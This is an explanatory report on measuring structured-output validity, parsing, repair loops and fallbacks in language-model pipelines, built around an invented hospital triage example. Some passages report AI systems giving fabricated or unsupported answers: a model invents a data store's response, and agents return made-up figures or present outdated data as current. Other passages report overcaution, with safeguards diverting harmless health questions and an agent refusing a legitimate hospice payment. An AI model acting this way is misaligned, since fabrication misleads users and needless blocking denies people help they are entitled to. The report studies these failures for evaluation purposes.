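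*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested whether enforcing a schema makes models follow it more often. Three models answered questions about 115 meeting transcripts in JSON, first with the schema only in the prompt and then with the provider also enforcing it. The share of outputs that satisfied the schema rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77.3% to 86.9% for a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. The limit of 2,048 tokens per reply may have cut some outputs short. Because some outputs failed even with enforcement, a hospital that uses it still has to count failures.

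### How strict the parser is

A validity rate depends on the parser as well as the model. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI agents that share a data store would use each other's results without being told that other agents existed. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol. In the first phase of this replication, the parser accepted a reply only if the entire reply was a single JSON value. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote a sentence or two before its JSON, and the parser rejected 309 of its replies. An agent dropped out after two failures in a row at the same step. This removed 138 agents and made all 50 runs invalid, so the first phase had no result for this model.

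A looser parser, which takes everything from the first opening bracket to the last closing one, would have accepted 308 of the 309 rejected replies. The second phase used such a parser and the original prompts. In that phase, none of the same model's 50 runs was lost, and in every run at least one agent read another's data. Because the prompts had changed too, the parser may not account for the whole difference between the phases.

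The choice of parser has a similar effect on ordinary accuracy scores. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares three rules for finding the final answer in a small model's stored replies to 1,319 school mathematics problems. Taking the last number in the reply gave an accuracy of 90.4%, taking the number after an agreed marker gave 87.9%, and looking for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.6%. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a strict rule discarded 617 of 1,000 replies from an even smaller model, often because the model had put a dollar sign before the number. A more flexible rule raised the model's accuracy score from 23.2% to 56.6%.

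Replies rejected for their format can be as accurate as accepted ones. In the driving study, a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters broke the required format in 388 replies. Rickesh and colleagues could still extract the right answer from 305 of them, or 79%, compared with 73% of the correctly formatted replies. Counting all 388 as wrong would have lowered the model's accuracy from 73.8% to 68.3%.

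A strict parser can also distort a comparison between kinds of cases. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) reports a setup in which the parser rejected 3,599 of 6,175 outputs, although 96.8% of the rejected outputs contained a valid label. A relaxed parser reduced the failure rate from 58.3% to 1.9% and raised accuracy from 85.7% to 90.2%. Accuracy rose much more, from 47.8% to 72.6%, on claims that the researchers had made false by negating them, where the strict parser had mostly been discarding correct answers.

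Loosening the parser can introduce errors. In the replication by Abrahamsson and colleagues, GPT-5.4 sometimes returned up to 16 JSON objects in one reply when the prompt asked for one. A parser that kept only the first object would have carried out the first of several actions and dropped the rest. In at least one case, the model had also made up the data store's response to its action. Rejecting such a reply is safer than guessing which part to use. The relaxed parser for numerical claims takes the first label it finds, which would be the wrong one if the model changed its answer later in the reply. An evaluator who stores the raw replies can run both a strict and a loose parser on them and report both results, as *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* does.

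### Where validity still separates systems

On short, clean texts, the validity rate is now of little use for evaluating strong models. Singh and colleagues gave 21 models Wikipedia passages with a schema in the prompt. For 19 of the models, fewer than 2% of outputs failed to parse, and six had no such failures. GPT-5.4 satisfied the schema in 99.97% of cases. A hospital choosing between such models would need to use other criteria or look at the later levels of checking, which few benchmarks cover.

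Models still differ on longer and messier inputs. With the meeting transcripts, the share of outputs that satisfied the schema ranged from 53.9% to 99.1% across 20 models, and GPT-5.4 was in the lower half. The difficulty of the question also matters. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), software failed to find an answer in 0.1% of the replies from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to a set of school science questions, and in 25.2% of its replies to a set of graduate-level ones. For the version with 70 billion parameters, the failure rate on the harder set was still 7.4%.

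The criterion is most clearly still useful for small models, which hospitals may want because they can run on the hospital's own computers. *When Agents Fail to Act* (Huang, Malwe and Wang, 2026) tested older models on reconciling invoices by calling tools that read documents and update a database. Qwen2.5 completed 13.9% of the tasks with 3 billion parameters, 57.3% with 7 billion, 96.6% with 14 billion and 100% with 32 billion. Most failures occurred because the model did not call a tool properly. The researchers read 200 failed cases from three of the smaller models. In about 68%, the model answered in prose without calling the tool. In the rest, the call was malformed, for example by using the name "database_query" for a tool called "db_query_tool".

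A pipeline that produces no malformed output in a test can still produce some in use. If it processes 1,000 test letters without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 300 failures in 100,000 letters. How much these failures matter depends on what the pipeline does with malformed output.

A validity rate measured in one technical setup may also not hold in another. GPT-5.4, which was almost perfect on the Wikipedia passages, lost 49 of 50 runs in the second phase of the replication because it kept returning several JSON objects at once. In the original laboratory, which reached the model through a different service, it never did this in 897 recorded steps. Abrahamsson and colleagues later sent the same 50 requests to GPT-5.4 mini by two routes. None of the replies directly from OpenAI contained more than one object, but seven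 or eight of the 50 sent through the intermediary OpenRouter did. A hospital that changes how it connects to a model should therefore measure the validity rate again, even if the model stays the same.

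## Repairing malformed output

A pipeline can often repair a malformed output by deleting the code fences around the JSON, inserting a missing comma or asking the model for another reply. An evaluator can judge how risky a repair is by whether it adds or changes content. Inserting the comma in Model B's reply did neither, but writing "routine" into an empty field would add an answer. The table lists five kinds of repair, from the safest to the riskiest.

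| Repair | Example | Does it add or change content? |
|---|---|---|
| Strip surrounding text | Delete code fences or "Here is my assessment:" | No, unless the deleted text held a warning |
| Fix syntax | Insert the comma after "urgent" | No, if the reply is complete |
| Normalise field names | Rename "urgency_level" to "urgency" | No, if the name has only one possible meaning |
| Ask the model again | Send the letter back with an error message | Any field may change |
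| Fill in missing values | Write "routine" in an empty field | Always |

The first three repairs follow fixed rules, so developers can test them in advance, but each can go wrong. The deleted text might have been a warning such as "Page 2 of the letter is missing, so this is provisional". A field called "priority" might hold the model's own judgement or the priority that the family doctor asked for. If a reply is cut off partway through "120 days", closing the bracket after "12" produces valid JSON, and the 12 days would pass a check that urgent patients are seen within 14. Software should therefore never fix the syntax of a reply that hit the length limit.

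Removing code fences often isn't enough to make an output valid. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models on a question-answering pipeline that stated the schema only in the prompt. Code fences were the most common fault, appearing in 681 of 1,126 failed outputs. Without the fences, only 48% of those 681 outputs satisfied the schema. Most of the others contained a text field that was too long. The software therefore needs to rerun all its checks after each repair before counting it as successful.

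### A bounded repair loop

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, describes a loop in which rules classify the fault and the next request states it. The loop allows a limited number of attempts and stops if the model repeats itself. In the hospital, it could work like this for each model's reply:

1. Store the reply exactly as it arrived, and note whether it reached the length limit.
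2. If the reply is complete, strip surrounding text, fix the syntax and normalise field names, in that order. Run every structural check after each change, and accept the output as soon as it passes.
3. If it still fails, list all the remaining faults, such as "confidence is 85 but must be between 0 and 1".
4. Ask the model again, sending the letter, the faulty reply and the list.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new reply. Give up after three extra requests, or sooner if the model repeats a fault that the list named.
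6. After giving up, send the letter to the nurse.

The repair loop never fills in a missing value. Its log should include every raw reply, every rule that changed a reply, every message sent to the model, and the reason the loop stopped.

The list in step 3 has to describe the output after cleaning. Verma's software checked the raw reply, so a fenced reply produced only a parsing error. Of 1,101 retry messages, 354 contained only this error, although the text inside the fences also broke the schema. Claude Haiku 4.5 put fences around all 475 of its first replies. Retrying produced valid output on the second attempt in 240 of these cases and within four attempts in 451. In the other 24, the same field was too long every time, and in 23 of them the length error appeared in only one retry message, the one before the final attempt. Verma recommends reporting the hidden error from the start but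 did not test whether this helps.

Cleaning first also makes the early stop in step 5 safer. Haiku repeated its fences on the second attempt in 165 cases, and 142 of those still ended in valid output. A loop that treated the fences as a repeated fault would have stopped early in all 165.

Error messages may not always help. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), when models made invalid moves in search tasks, asking again without comment worked better than explaining the error, because the models often repeated an invalid move after seeing it. But a silent retry needs some randomness in the model's output. *Hybrid AI Patterns* points out that an unchanged request gets the same reply at temperature zero, the setting that removes this randomness. Verma's results don't show whether the error message helped, because every retry included it. A hospital could try both methods on its own malformed outputs.

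### Why the same letters keep failing

If every attempt had an independent 92% chance of success, one retry would leave 0.64% of the letters (8% of 8%) without a usable output, raising the validity rate from 92% to 99.4%. In the invented example, the rate reaches only 98% because repair succeeds for 60 of the 80 failures rather than the expected 74.

If some letters are harder than others, that would explain the gap. Suppose the hospital's only repair is to ask once more. Suppose 16 of the letters always fail, perhaps because they are very long, and each of the other 984 succeeds on 93.5% of attempts. On the first attempt, the 16 fail along with 64 of the others. The retry fixes 60 of those 64 and none of the 16, which leaves 20 failures. Further retries could fix only four of those, so the validity rate could never exceed 98.4%.

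Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RetryRoute*, measured this effect in image editing. Across six models, a retry after a failure succeeded only 17–53% as often as a first attempt. They also prove a formula for it. If each input has its own fixed chance of success, q, the chance that a retry succeeds after one failure is

mean of q − (variance of q) ÷ (1 − mean of q).

For the hospital's letters, the mean is 0.92 and the variance about 0.0138, which gives 0.92 − 0.17 = 0.75, or 60 of 80. The variance can't be negative, so a retry under these conditions is never more likely to succeed than a first attempt. An error message changes those conditions, which is how Haiku could go from no valid outputs on the first attempt to 240 of 475 on the second.

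Retrying with a different model can also help. One image model succeeded on 67% of first attempts. When it retried the edits it had failed, it succeeded on only 15%, while another model succeeded on 45% of them. The hospital would need a fourth model for this, because using Model A in place of Model B would give Model A two votes.

Outputs that pass only after a failure also deserve less trust. When Cui and colleagues had a second judging model review accepted edits, it confirmed 84–93% of those accepted at the first attempt but only 51–75% of those accepted later. Their loop checked whether edits followed the instructions, so the figures may not apply to checks for valid JSON. Still, a letter that needs three attempts is probably harder than most, so consultants checking a sample should include plenty of such letters.

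### How repair changes a model's score

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models had to judge whether an agent in a simple grid world had completed its task. In a supporting test, ten models described scenes from this world in JSON, giving details such as the agent's position and the objects in view. The repair rules could extract the JSON, correct its syntax and standardise field names, but nothing more. The 1,440 responses fell into five groups:

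| Outcome | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly valid JSON | 897 | 62.3% |
| Recoverable by fixed rules | 269 | 18.7% |
| Otherwise unparsable | 121 | 8.4% |
| Broke off at the length limit | 72 | 5.0% |
| API error (the request to the provider failed) | 81 | 5.6% |

Fixed rules raised the usable share of replies from 62% to 81%. Most of the remaining failures came from three models. Gemini 2.0 Flash accounted for all the API errors, Kimi K2.5 for all the replies that were cut off, and Gemini 3 Flash for 114 of the 121 other unparsable replies. Retrying might fix the API errors, and a higher length limit might fix the cut-off replies, but neither is an obvious remedy for the other unparsable replies.

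Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the setup that produced Gemini 3 Flash's output and reran the test. The share of replies that parsed rose from 0.208 to 0.993. The model's average score, which counts unusable replies as zero, rose from 0.168 to 0.788, moving it from far below GPT-5.4's 0.616 to well above it. The replies that parsed in the first run had averaged 0.807, which suggests that the low score mostly reflected formatting problems. The second run produced new replies rather than repairing the old ones, and Zhang and colleagues reported its results separately from the original scores.

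Evaluations also differ in when they let a model retry. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which tests models on legal documents, repeats a request only if the service returned no answer. *HippoCamp* (2026), a test of agents on personal computers, also repeats a task after a malformed or empty answer, but never after a wrong one. A model with poor formatting would do better under *HippoCamp*'s policy. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the policy varied by model. Models that often returned malformed answers typically got at least three reruns, which makes the comparison more lenient toward them.

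### Repair in working software

A repair loop only helps if something detects the fault. In *Comfrey* (ICSE 2026), Shao, Huang and colleagues ran 300 tests on each of 50 open-source applications built on language models. About half of the tests failed because the model's output did not suit the software that received it. For example, one planning application looks for tasks that begin with "Task 1." and silently drops any that the model writes with a colon instead of the full stop.

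Comfrey is a program that sits between the model and the rest of an application. It infers from the application's code what kind of output the software requires, then checks each output and repairs it, using fixed rules where possible. In 30,000 new tests on 100 applications, it raised the pass rate from 49.6% to 81.5%. Having the model check and correct its own output raised the rate to 68.5%. Almost none of the 15,124 original failures raised a software error, so retrying after errors prevented only 38 of them.

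These failures include more than malformed JSON. About a third involved repetition, and even mixing British and American spelling could count. Comfrey also makes repairs that would be risky in a hospital, such as adding a missing JSON key. It damaged 62 correct outputs. The published pass rate does not seem to subtract them, but doing so would lower it only to 81.3%. For triage, it would matter most whether any such repair had changed "urgent" to "routine", which a pass rate can't show.

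*AgentFixer*, a 2026 paper by Mulian, Galanti and colleagues at IBM, attributes nearly 38% of task failures in production agents to parsing problems. Their system now tries several parsers in turn, starting with strict schema validation and ending with methods that include "fuzzy" repair of the JSON. They report that this made the system more robust but give no figures. A log would need to record which parser accepted each output, because fuzzy repair involves more guesswork.

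### When a wrong value reaches later stages

A wrong value in valid JSON passes to the next stage just as a correct one would. *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests when later stages can recover from such a fault. The researchers had a four-stage pipeline work through 120 mathematics problems, and inserted a wrong intermediate step and a wrong answer into the first stage's output. When each later stage saw only the message from the stage before it, the pipeline built on their main model, Qwen3-14B, kept 37% of its fault-free accuracy. When all the later stages could also see the original problem, it kept 69% of the fault-free accuracy for that arrangement. Showing the problem to only the first of these later stages produced nearly all of the gain.

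Adding a model to inspect the work helped only if the inspector was given the problem the pipeline was solving. Without the problem, the inspector corrected nothing on two of the four models tested, and on the other two it reduced the accuracy of fault-free pipelines by 19 and 13 percentage points. The experiment covers only small open models, one type of fault and problems with a definite answer. On three of the four models, a single request outperformed the fault-free four-stage pipeline.

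The results suggest that the hospital should include the original letter when it asks a model to replace a missing value. A model that sees only the broken JSON can fix the formatting, but it would have to guess a missing urgency level. With the letter, it can assess the urgency again, and the log should record this as a new answer rather than a correction of the old one.

### Whether repair hides defects

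Some engineers would rather let malformed output fail, because repair can hide a problem that needs fixing. Suppose an update to the models lowers the hospital's raw validity rate from 92% to 80%, and the software repairs 180 of the 200 failures. The final rate is still 98%, so a report that gives only this number would not reveal that malformed outputs had more than doubled.

The hospital can avoid this by reporting raw, repaired and unrepaired outputs separately: 920, 60 and 20 before the update, and 800, 180 and 20 after it. It should also divide the repaired outputs by type of repair. If fixed rules repaired 45 of the 60 outputs before the update and new requests to a model repaired the other 15, consultants could read all 15 letters in which an answer might have changed.

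Retry counts can show differences between models that don't appear in the final outputs. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), which tests how well models generate random samples, discards malformed replies and allows up to five retries. In one category, Llama-3.2-1B needed at least one retry in 68.6% of calls, while GPT-5.4 needed none. Stronger models can also need retries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed at least one in 10.9% of calls in another category.

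The counts also have to include faults hidden by other faults. Verma gave Haiku a new prompt with examples of correct and incorrect formatting. The share of attempts with code fences fell from 49% to 25%, but the share that failed visibly because of an overlong field rose from 14.4% to 22.7%. Under the old prompt, fences had hidden more of the overlong fields. When Verma also counted the overlong fields inside fences, the share was 37.8% with the old prompt and 36.9% with the new one.

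## What the pipeline does when it has no usable answer

When every repair has failed, 20 of the hospital's 1,000 letters still have no usable output. The pipeline sends them to the triage nurse, but it could instead mark them all "routine", apply a simpler rule or stop running. Each fallback depends on an assumption about which outcome is safe. Stopping is usually safe for a lift whose controller has failed, for example, but not for a ventilator.

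| Fallback | In the hospital | What it assumes | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed default | Mark the letter "routine" | This answer does little harm when it is wrong | Many of the failed letters are urgent |
| Last valid value | Reuse the level of the patient's previous letter | Nothing important has changed | The patient has got worse |
| Simpler model or rule | Search the letter for phrases such as "weight loss" | The substitute can handle these cases | The cases are hard for the substitute too |
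| Abstention | Return "no answer" | The recipient will not mistake this for a negative answer | Other software reads a blank as "not urgent" |
| Referral to a person | Send the letter to the nurse | A qualified person has time to read it | The queue is long or nobody is working through it |
| Stopping | Halt all sorting until someone fixes the fault | A delay is harmless | Urgent letters wait with the rest |

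### When the assumptions fail

A fixed default answer is the easiest fallback to program, but it can badly distort results. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a system for detecting evasive answers by politicians. The system assigned the label "Explicit" whenever it could not read the model's output. With Qwen3-32B, this happened for 37.99% of outputs when the reasoning mode was off and almost never when it was on, so comparing the two modes partly measures how well the model formatted its output.

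If the answer is a probability, a more neutral default is the prior, the probability before the model has seen the evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) scores unusable answers at the prior and flags them. For the hospital, the prior would be 5%, the share of all letters that are urgent. But 5% would be far too low if half of the failed letters were urgent.

When a pipeline reuses the last valid value after a failure, the failure can look like a decision to keep that value. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026), models revised their estimates over many rounds, and a model whose requests kept failing retained its previous estimate. In one trial this happened 37.87% of the time, so a reader could have mistaken missing replies for a firm opinion. The paper excludes the carried-forward estimates from its main summaries for this task and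 reports that including them would not have changed the main findings.

Old values also need a date that the next stage checks. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) asked five AI agents for India's current population and made the tool return the 2011 census figure. The tool's response included the year, but three agents presented the figure as current. In the hospital, the man with trouble swallowing might have an earlier letter about his heartburn, correctly marked "routine", and reusing that level would hide his new symptoms.

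A simpler substitute works best when its task is also simpler. *M-GATE* (2026), a language test, asks models yes-or-no questions about grammar. If a reply doesn't begin with "yes" or "no", a second model reads only the reply and classifies it as one or the other. This happened for fewer than 2% of replies, and the researchers found no mistakes in about 50 such cases per language. With 50 cases, the true error rate could still be about 6%, but that would affect only 0.12% of all replies. Using a word search to determine how urgent a letter is would be much harder.

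Simple rules can also decide when a fallback should start. In *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026), language models diagnosed faults from machine data. The paper classes 20 of 1,600 diagnoses as safety-critical because the model rated the severity low or medium despite a high anomaly score. It recommends escalating automatically when the model reports low severity and the score is high. Disagreement between models can also trigger a fallback.

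An abstention needs its own value rather than an empty field, so that the next stage doesn't treat "no answer" as "none". *SilentProbe* (2026) studies services that return an empty result, without an error, when they don't recognise a search term. One model searched for "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", and all three searches found nothing because the service used the term "it". The agent tried another term in only 11 of the 94 runs that ended with an empty result, and none of those attempts succeeded. Users received a false negative in 41% of cases and a made-up figure in 12%.

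Referral and stopping both failed in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, and the requests created a backlog, which delayed some responses and so added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, adds that some of the cars blocked each other. Waymo eventually paused the service and told the cars to pull over and park, which was the safe state but takes longer to reach than a standstill.

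### How a default can miss a fifth of the urgent letters

Suppose 10 of the hospital's 20 fallback letters are urgent. This is plausible if very ill patients have longer letters and longer letters lead to malformed output more often. The table compares three fallbacks, assuming the nurse judges every letter correctly.

| Fallback | Urgent letters missed | Routine letters marked urgent | Accuracy lost | Letters a person reads |
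|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default "routine" | 10 of 50 (20%) | 0 | 1 point | 0 |
| Default "urgent" | 0 | 10 | 1 point | 0 |
| Referral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 (2%) |

The default "routine" misses a fifth of all urgent letters, but overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point because 10 errors are 1% of 1,000 letters. The default "urgent" lowers accuracy by the same amount but misses no urgent letters. If the nurse needs five minutes per letter, referral takes 100 minutes per 1,000 letters processed.

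If the fallback letters were like the rest, only one of the 20 would be urgent. Defaulting to "routine" would then miss 2% of urgent letters and lower accuracy by 0.1 points. A consultant could tell which of these cases applies by reading the 20 letters.

### Five things to measure

An evaluator can describe a fallback with five measurements:

1. **Frequency:** the share of all cases that reach the fallback, which is 2% for the hospital.
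2. **Cases:** how the fallback cases differ from the rest. In the example, 50% of them are urgent, compared with 5% of all letters.
3. **Severity:** how much harm the fallback's wrong answers could do.
4. **Needless use:** the share of fallback cases that the ordinary route would have handled correctly. For the hospital, someone could read the malformed replies and check whether they contained the right urgency level.
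5. **Visibility:** the share of fallbacks that both the record and the person using the result can recognise as such.

A pipeline can rarely use its fallback and still make many hidden errors. *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026) had small models turn customers' orders into several structured formats. With the EXR format, almost every output parsed, but 10.3% of one model's outputs were wrong with no visible sign of error. With the WORDS format, more outputs failed to parse, but only 4.5% had hidden errors. A company that switched from WORDS to EXR would have fewer fallbacks but more than twice as many hidden errors.

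Severity is difficult to measure because fallback cases are often harder than others. *Look Before You Reason* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) describes a method for answering questions about images. The model writes the coordinates of the relevant part of the image, and software then amplifies that part's influence on the answer. If the coordinates are missing or malformed, the model continues without amplification. The last column below comes from a separate test in which the researchers turned amplification off for every question.

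| Benchmark | Fallback frequency | Accuracy on fallback cases | Accuracy on other cases | Accuracy lost with amplification off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 6.8% | 69.2% | 83.6% | 5.7 points |
| HR-Bench | 5.0% | 70.0% | 73.8% | 3.8 points |
| COCO-ObjQA | 1.5% | 66.4% | 92.0% | 1.0 point |

On COCO-ObjQA, accuracy was 25.6 points lower in the fallback cases, but turning amplification off for all cases lowered it by only one point, so most of the gap probably comes from the fallback questions being harder. On HR-Bench, the loss of amplification could explain the entire gap. The comparison isn't exact, because amplification might have helped the fallback cases more or less than the average case. An evaluator can measure how much accuracy a fallback loses by running both it and the ordinary route on cases the ordinary route can handle, then comparing the results.

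The mix of cases that reach the fallback can also change over time. Training reduced the fallback frequency on COCO-ObjQA from 2.5% to 1.5%, while accuracy on the fallback cases fell from 79.8% to 66.4%. Accuracy may have fallen because training moved the easier cases out of the fallback, rather than because the fallback itself got worse.

### Health questions that Claude Fable 5 did not answer

Some pipelines fall back because of a request's topic rather than a technical fault. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that sends requests it associates with cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) entered each of 500 questions from a collection of health searches once during Fable 5's first four days.

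The safeguard diverted 243 questions (48.6%) before an answer began and cut off another 21 partway through. Fable 5 completed the remaining 236. Anthropic had put the rate at under 5% of sessions, but that figure covered all uses of the model. The safeguard diverted 32 of 36 questions about cancer, compared with 5 of 19 about mental health. It diverted "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" but not the same question about high blood pressure.

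This gives good evidence of how often diversions happened and in what kinds of cases, and an on-screen notice made each one visible. But the researchers didn't record what Opus 4.8 answered, so severity is unknown. The question about blue lips seems harmless, but nobody independently judged the questions, so the study can't show how often diversions were needless. Adiniaev and colleagues consider the 21 truncated answers more worrying clinically than the diversions, because a reader may get part of an answer without the qualification that usually follows.

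The 48.6% figure applies only to June 9–12. Anthropic suspended access on June 12 and restored it on July 1 with an additional classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the biology classifier now triggers on many fewer harmless requests than at launch.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports how diverted answers scored on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% when the safeguard diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The two sets of tasks were different, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of diversion.

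### Silent fallback

An unrecorded fallback can undermine a research finding. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) studied language models that judge which of two answers, A or B, is better. In one experiment, two judges debated for up to three rounds of rebuttal. When the software couldn't read a judge's verdict, it recorded "A" in the first round and kept the previous verdict in later rounds.

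Debate appeared to help weak judges a great deal, but some of the improvement could have come from formatting. When the small model Qwen3-1.7B debated with the stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy was 0.317 higher at the end than in the first round. Suppose that A is correct in half of the comparisons, that 40% of first-round verdicts are unreadable, and that the final verdicts in those cases are readable and 90% correct. Accuracy would then rise by 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.16 even if no judge had changed its answer.

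The researchers would have to rerun the experiment to check whether this happened, because the software stored the verdicts but not the raw replies or a record of which ones it failed to parse. They acknowledge this and treat the result as suggestive. They recommend that such studies report how often parsing succeeds, state the fallback rule, and keep the raw outputs.

*When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) describes the same problem in evaluating security logs. When a parser discards correct answers, no error message appears, and the evaluation finishes and reports an accuracy as usual.

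A pipeline can make its fallbacks visible with little extra work. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) reports 414 failures in software that evaluates AI agents, including 220 in which a provider blocked the content and 187 with malformed JSON. The software retried the affected scoring requests or sent them elsewhere, and logged the failures separately so that they didn't lower the agents' scores.

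Developers sometimes have a reason to hide a fallback. Anthropic initially hid Fable 5's safeguard for requests about developing advanced language models. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, it explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, and that it could target an invisible one more narrowly. It then made the safeguard visible and called hiding it "the wrong tradeoff". A hospital has no comparable reason for secrecy, because the people who write the letters aren't trying to get past the pipeline.

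### Fault injection

Fallbacks are rare in ordinary tests. A trial with 1,000 letters produces only 20 fallbacks, and it may not include an outage at a model provider. Engineers therefore use fault injection: they deliberately break an input, a tool or a connection to see how the system responds.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that sits between an AI agent and its tools. For each request, the program notes which tool the agent is calling, determines whether to inject a fault and, if so, changes or withholds the response. It then records what it did. It can alter single characters, replace words, return the wrong type of data, send an error message, delay the response or never respond. A fault can affect one request, come and go, or continue for the rest of the run.

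The researchers based the mix of faults on problems reported for 1,774 public collections of tool software, and 91.3% of the faults in the mix are permanent. Since people are more likely to report a persistent problem than a brief one, the researchers treat the mix as a stress test, not a forecast. With these faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger of the two models kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one.

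Their experiment also shows why fault injection needs a comparison without faults. In 27 of 450 runs with faults, an agent gave a plausible answer without proper evidence from its tools, which looks like a silent fallback. But the same thing happened in 21 runs where the program passed everything through unchanged and in 16 runs without the program, so the faults did not cause most of these answers.

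The amount of damage also has to be clear. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sets a fault probability for each step that uses a tool, so tasks with more of these steps are more likely to have a fault. If the probability per step is λ and the faults are independent, a task with k such steps has at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ. For λ = 0.1 and five steps, this is 41%.

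Faults that produce an error message are the easiest to handle. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks. Agents treated the tool's response as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials when the tool had worked. Instructing two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference. A system can also detect degraded evidence and still fail to recover from it.

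Developers can use the same method to test a remedy. Mazumder and Lia record a normal run, then replay it with one tool response changed, so any new behaviour must come from that change or from randomness in the agent. They then add a remedy and repeat the same fault. For their weakest agent, retrying raised the number of timeout scenarios it passed from 3 of 10 to all 10. With outdated data, it passed only 3 or 4 of 10, whichever remedy they tried.

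The hospital could run the following tests on letters whose urgency the panel has already judged, with many urgent ones among them.

| Injected fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| None | The letter takes the ordinary route |
| Cut off every reply from Model B | New requests, then referral to the nurse |
| Make all three models unavailable | Referral of every letter, with an alert to staff |
| Remove a page from the scan | Referral with a note that the letter is incomplete |
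| Change Model B's "urgent" to "routine" | Referral, or at least a visible warning |

The pipeline would fail the last test. For the man with trouble swallowing, the changed reply would make the vote two to one for "routine", and every structural check would pass. No fallback would start because the pipeline would have what looks like a usable answer.

### The price of caution

A cautious fallback can make a system safer but less useful. *AutoAgent0* (2026) tests this in simulated driving. One program proposes paths for the car, and another checks them against fixed rules. If every path fails, the car needs a fallback. The table shows results for one driving program with different fallbacks.

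| Setup | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Checks, with conservative braking | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| Better detection of surroundings, with conservative braking | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Better detection, with a random manoeuvre | 73.0% | 0.210 |
| Better detection, with a manoeuvre that a model chooses and revises | 83.4% | 0.145 |

Adding the checks and conservative braking prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions but slightly reduced the share of successful routes. Better detection then reduced collisions further and raised the share of successful routes, partly because the car no longer braked for objects that weren't there. The best way to reduce the downsides of a cautious fallback may therefore be to reduce its unnecessary use without changing how it works.

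Having more manoeuvres available helped only when the pipeline chose well among them. Random manoeuvres caused about four times as many collisions as braking and completed no more routes. Letting a model choose and revise the manoeuvre raised the success rate by more than nine points but caused nearly three times as many collisions as braking. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious the collisions were, which the count doesn't show.

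The simulator also paused while the model chose a manoeuvre, which typically took about 4.2 seconds. A real car at 50 km/h would travel 58 metres in that time. The results therefore don't show that the model's manoeuvres would work on a road, where the car would still need a simple fallback until the model responded.

Refusing to act can also fail the person who needs help. In one of Bousetouane's tests, a financial agent scored about 9 out of 10 for safety but only 4 for completing its task, because it did not make a legitimate payment related to hospice care. Anthropic accepted a similar tradeoff with Fable 5. According to *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company deliberately sets its safeguards to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Sending such requests to another model hurts users less than refusing them,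 provided that the other model answers well.

The objection matters little to the hospital if the pipeline refers 2% of letters to the nurse. At the health study's rate of 48.6%, the nurse would need about 40 hours to read the referred letters from every 1,000, and the pipeline would save little work. If many of those referrals were unnecessary, the hospital should fix their cause before considering a default answer.

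The nurse can be overloaded even if only 2% of letters reach the nurse on average, because failures often happen together, as they did in San Francisco. Suppose the hospital receives 50 letters a day and the nurse can read 30. On a normal day, one letter reaches the nurse. If the models are unavailable for three days, 150 letters do, and 60 are still waiting at the end of the third day. The hospital needs a plan for this case, such as calling in a second nurse. It could also use a word search to move letters that mention weight loss or trouble swallowing to the front of the queue. The search is too crude to decide which letters are routine, but it can help the nurse reach the urgent ones sooner.

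## What happens when models or repeated runs disagree

The hospital's fallback starts only when an output is unusable. It did not start for the letter about trouble swallowing, because the other two models outvoted Model C, which had answered "routine". An evaluator needs to know how often models disagree like this and why, because answers to the same letter can differ in three ways.

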